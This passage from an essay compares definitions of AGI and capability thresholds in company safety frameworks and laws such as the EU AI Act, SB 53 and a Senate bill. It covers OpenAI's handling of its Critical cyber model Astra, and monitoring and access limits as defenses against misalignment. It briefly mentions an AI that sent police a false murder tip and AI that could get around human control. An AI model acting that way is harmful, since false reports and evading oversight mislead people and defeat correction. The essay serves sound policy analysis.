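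The Charter doesn't specify who estimates this chance or who judges whether the rival is safety-conscious. How close a rival is to the trigger also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Shane Legg gives even odds of his "minimal AGI" by 2028, so a leading rival might already be close by that definition. But the Charter's definition includes physical work, and a rival could automate all of its own research and still be more than two years from building systems that outperform roofers and nurses.

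The promise also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally likely to build AGI first, and there is a 90% chance that one of them will do it within two years. Each rival then has a 30% chance of being first. If "success" means getting there first, neither rival meets the condition, even though this is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about. If it means building AGI at all within two years, both rivals might meet the condition, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

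On April 26, 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, OpenAI published a new set of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which doesn't repeat the promise. Altman expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

This is weaker than the Charter because Altman expects cooperation but doesn't commit OpenAI to it, sets no trigger, and never suggests that OpenAI would stop competing. It is more useful in one way, because it could apply when several companies are level or when OpenAI is ahead. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki then supported an international body that could coordinate a slowdown, which would suit a close race better than a promise to help one winner.

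The term AGI appears only twice in the new principles, compared with 12 times in the Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift of attention from a future AGI to the effects AI is already having. Altman commits to being open about when and why the principles change, but doesn't explain why the promise is missing or whether it still applies.

### A safety plan for "Exceptional AGI"

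Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, uses a definition of AGI more sensibly. It is designed for Exceptional AGI (the 99th percentile of skilled adults), but no duty begins when a system reaches that level. The definition describes the capabilities that researchers' methods will eventually have to handle.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems). They concentrate on misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, developers look for dangerous abilities early, then protect the model from theft, restrict who can use those abilities, and monitor for attempts to get around the restrictions.

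The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly through "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge work they would struggle to judge alone. The second is for developers to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, in case the training has failed.

Because the plan sets a high level, it has to deal with some hard problems. A system at the 99th percentile in most cognitive work could do AI research, write convincing lies and find software flaws about as well as top experts. Shah and colleagues also assume that progress won't stop at the human level. They assume abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power and research effort, so developers can learn from each generation of models before the next. They accept that abilities could still grow very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up the research.

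The plan leaves superintelligence for later, but a system's abilities don't all improve together. OpenAI's agents have solved a problem that no mathematician had solved, while its best public models still can't reliably do Epoch AI's office work. Amplified oversight therefore has to handle superhuman work in some fields well before any system is an Exceptional AGI overall. Mathematics is the easiest field to start with, since a computer can check the proofs.

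The focus on misuse and misalignment also leaves out most of what worries people who use an economic definition. Job loss and concentrated power are structural risks, and Shah and colleagues could solve every technical problem in the plan without reducing either. Leaving these risks out is reasonable for a technical plan, but a government that adopted it as its whole AGI policy would have no way to help people who lost their jobs.

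### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a specific ability, such as automating AI research, that triggers a safety measure once a system shows it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies whose policies use such thresholds. Only one of the policies, Magic's, has AGI in its title.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could create new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

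| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Levels | High and Critical | Separate thresholds for different dangers | Critical capability levels, plus tracked levels in some areas |
| Example | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | AI doubling the rate of AI progress | Abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards |
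| Main weakness | Terms such as "many" and "hardened" need judgment | Getting harder to rule out | Relies on the company's own judgment |

The clearest test of such a threshold came in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

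On August 7 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule this out for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. OpenAI took these steps without proof that Astra was dangerous, because the burden was on showing that it wasn't. This is a practical answer to what Shah and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, since proof might not come until an attack had happened.

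OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its training. The pause followed the evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run of this type on hold.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman talked about the AGI era. The Critical rating required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards in place, whereas Brockman's remark didn't require it to do anything.

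Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows that even a specific trigger may need clarifying. Version 3.0 of the policy referred to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the rate at which AI improves. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

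The two readings could give opposite results. Anthropic's engineers now merge so much more code than in 2024 that the company might well have passed the threshold under the productivity reading. Under the other reading, METR's October estimate of a near doubling in the pace of improvement isn't enough to tell whether it has, because AI was only part of the cause and the comparison was with the recent past, not with 2018–2024.

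In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier version of the threshold. It wrote that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The consequences of reaching a threshold matter as much as its wording. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The rewritten policy of February 2026 relies more on published safety goals and risk reports. A later clarification states that Anthropic can still pause when the policy doesn't require it, though it could do so without any policy.

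Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar structure, with critical capability levels. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its account of the framework to add "tracked" levels in some areas. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

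*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the same complaint about OpenAI, and a more specific one. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. This phrase has the same problem as AGI because it doesn't specify how superhuman the agent must be, or at which parts of research. A capability threshold is easier to apply than AGI only if whoever sets it has described the capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement.

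### One system and four triggers

Suppose a law requires a company to stop further training, until outside inspectors approve its safeguards, as soon as it has built an AGI. The company has a new model with the following abilities:

- It does at least as well as the median professional at 90% of desk work, and beats that person at nearly all of it. Desk work makes up half of all paid work. The model can't do any physical work.
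- In unfamiliar situations, it makes a serious mistake without warning 4% of the time, compared with 1% for a competent person.
- In a test, it breaks into 40 of 50 well-protected computer systems through flaws nobody knew about, with no human help.

The table shows whether the company would have to stop under three definitions of AGI, and under a law that used OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity instead.

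| Trigger | Must the company stop? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | No | The model outperforms people at no more than 45% of all paid work |
| Marcus | No | It is less reliable than people |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, if 90% is "most" tasks | It reaches the median of skilled adults on 90% of non-physical tasks |
| Critical cybersecurity threshold | Yes | It exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided |

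Under the Charter's definition, the company could keep going until somebody gave the model a good enough robot body. If the model could then outperform people at a fifth of physical work, it would outperform them at about 55% of all paid work, up from about 45%. The company would have to stop, even though the model would be no better at breaking into computers.

Marcus's definition has the opposite problem as a trigger. If the company reduced the model's serious mistakes from 4% to 1%, it would be closer to having to stop, even though the model would be safer in at least one respect. Marcus never proposed the definition as a legal trigger.

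If the company retrained the model so that it could no longer break into any of the 50 systems, only the last row of the table would change, which is how a rule about computer attacks should work. But that row would stay the same if the model also became the most persuasive speaker in the world, so a law with only this trigger would not cover that danger.

### What laws define

The main laws on advanced AI mostly avoid the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI" models, a similar-sounding category with a much lower threshold. A general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't have to perform them as well as people do, so the models behind ordinary chatbots qualify.

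The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including risk assessments and incident reports. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules.

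Counting operations is more practical than judging intelligence, because a company knows roughly how much computing it has bought before training begins. But the count is only a rough guide to danger. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2×10^25 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 7×10^23, far below the European threshold. A fixed limit therefore covers fewer dangerous models over time unless regulators lower it. The EU reduces this problem by letting the European Commission designate models below the limit.

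The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by April 1, 2026. The vagueness of the term "AGI" does little harm here because the committee had to be set up by a fixed date, whether or not AGI had arrived.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals and can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. To qualify, the AI must also have at least the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

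The second condition is close to what many people call AGI, since a system only has to match humans at most tasks. Bostrom's superintelligence far exceeds them at virtually everything. The third condition is supposed to narrow the definition, but the words "potential" and "plausibly" could let it cover almost any agent that writes software. If Congress passed the bill with this wording, a company might count as building superintelligence under the law several years before its own researchers thought it was.

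### Should people drop the term?

Toner thinks people use "AGI" both to predict that the world will change suddenly at some point and to point out that AI still has a long way to go. For the first purpose, she would instead use her specific milestones, which also include AI that becomes conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. For the second, it is enough to talk about AI far more capable than today's.

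She also suggests milestones such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. These help show what someone means by a transformed world, but safety planners can't use them as triggers, because anyone who waited for one before preparing would be much too late.

Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful as a rough direction, because it is further from current systems than AGI is. A reader of her essay replied that weird and misleading definitions of the word were already starting to appear. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is some evidence for this.

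In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that one problem with AGI as a research goal is an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they share a word. OpenAI's 2019 deal is a good example, since the announcement and the contract described two different systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think talk of AGI makes choices about what is worth building look like technical questions. They recommend that researchers set more specific goals, pursue several at once, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

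In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) raise a different objection, that no level of capability will bring sudden, large effects when AI reaches it. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but people can't agree on whether AGI exists. The economic effects of AI come as organizations adopt it and reorganize their work, which takes years. They also distinguish capability from power, because what an AI can do in the world depends partly on what people let it control. Companies and governments should therefore not plan around one dramatic moment.

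Their argument fits the productivity figures well, but it is less convincing for security. OpenAI had to restrict Astra weeks before its release, when it had not yet had any economic effect. A model that can break into computers may need only an internet connection to do so. A threshold for hacking makes sense because hacking can do harm soon after a model becomes capable of it, even if the effects on office work take a decade.

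The best argument for keeping a shared word like "AGI" is that people working from a list of milestones can overlook how the capabilities combine. If separate teams study hacking, biology and job automation, each might conclude that its own problem is manageable while nobody prepares for a single system that can do all three. A broad term also helps people act together before they agree on details. More than 50,000 people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and a technical list of capability thresholds probably would not have attracted as many. OpenAI's stated mission is still to make sure that AGI benefits everyone. Replacing "AGI" with "systems that can automate 70% of remote work" would make the mission easier to check but probably narrower than OpenAI intends.

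Specific thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone has thought of and decided to include. The AI that sent police a false tip about a murder, for example, didn't need to cross anyone's threshold to do so. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and left the risk to other policies, such as limits on using its products for political campaigns. Just over a year later, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation, a similar risk, to its critical levels in September 2025.

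OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own framework in August, writing that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. The cybersecurity threshold had worked in that OpenAI acted on it, but OpenAI still had to add safeguards for training and testing that its framework hadn't spelled out.

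A general trigger can prompt developers to look for unexpected dangers without requiring a definition of AGI. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. Anthropic can compare two of its own models much more easily than it can decide whether either is an AGI. The report is due even if the new model crosses no specific threshold, so somebody has to look for problems the thresholds don't cover.
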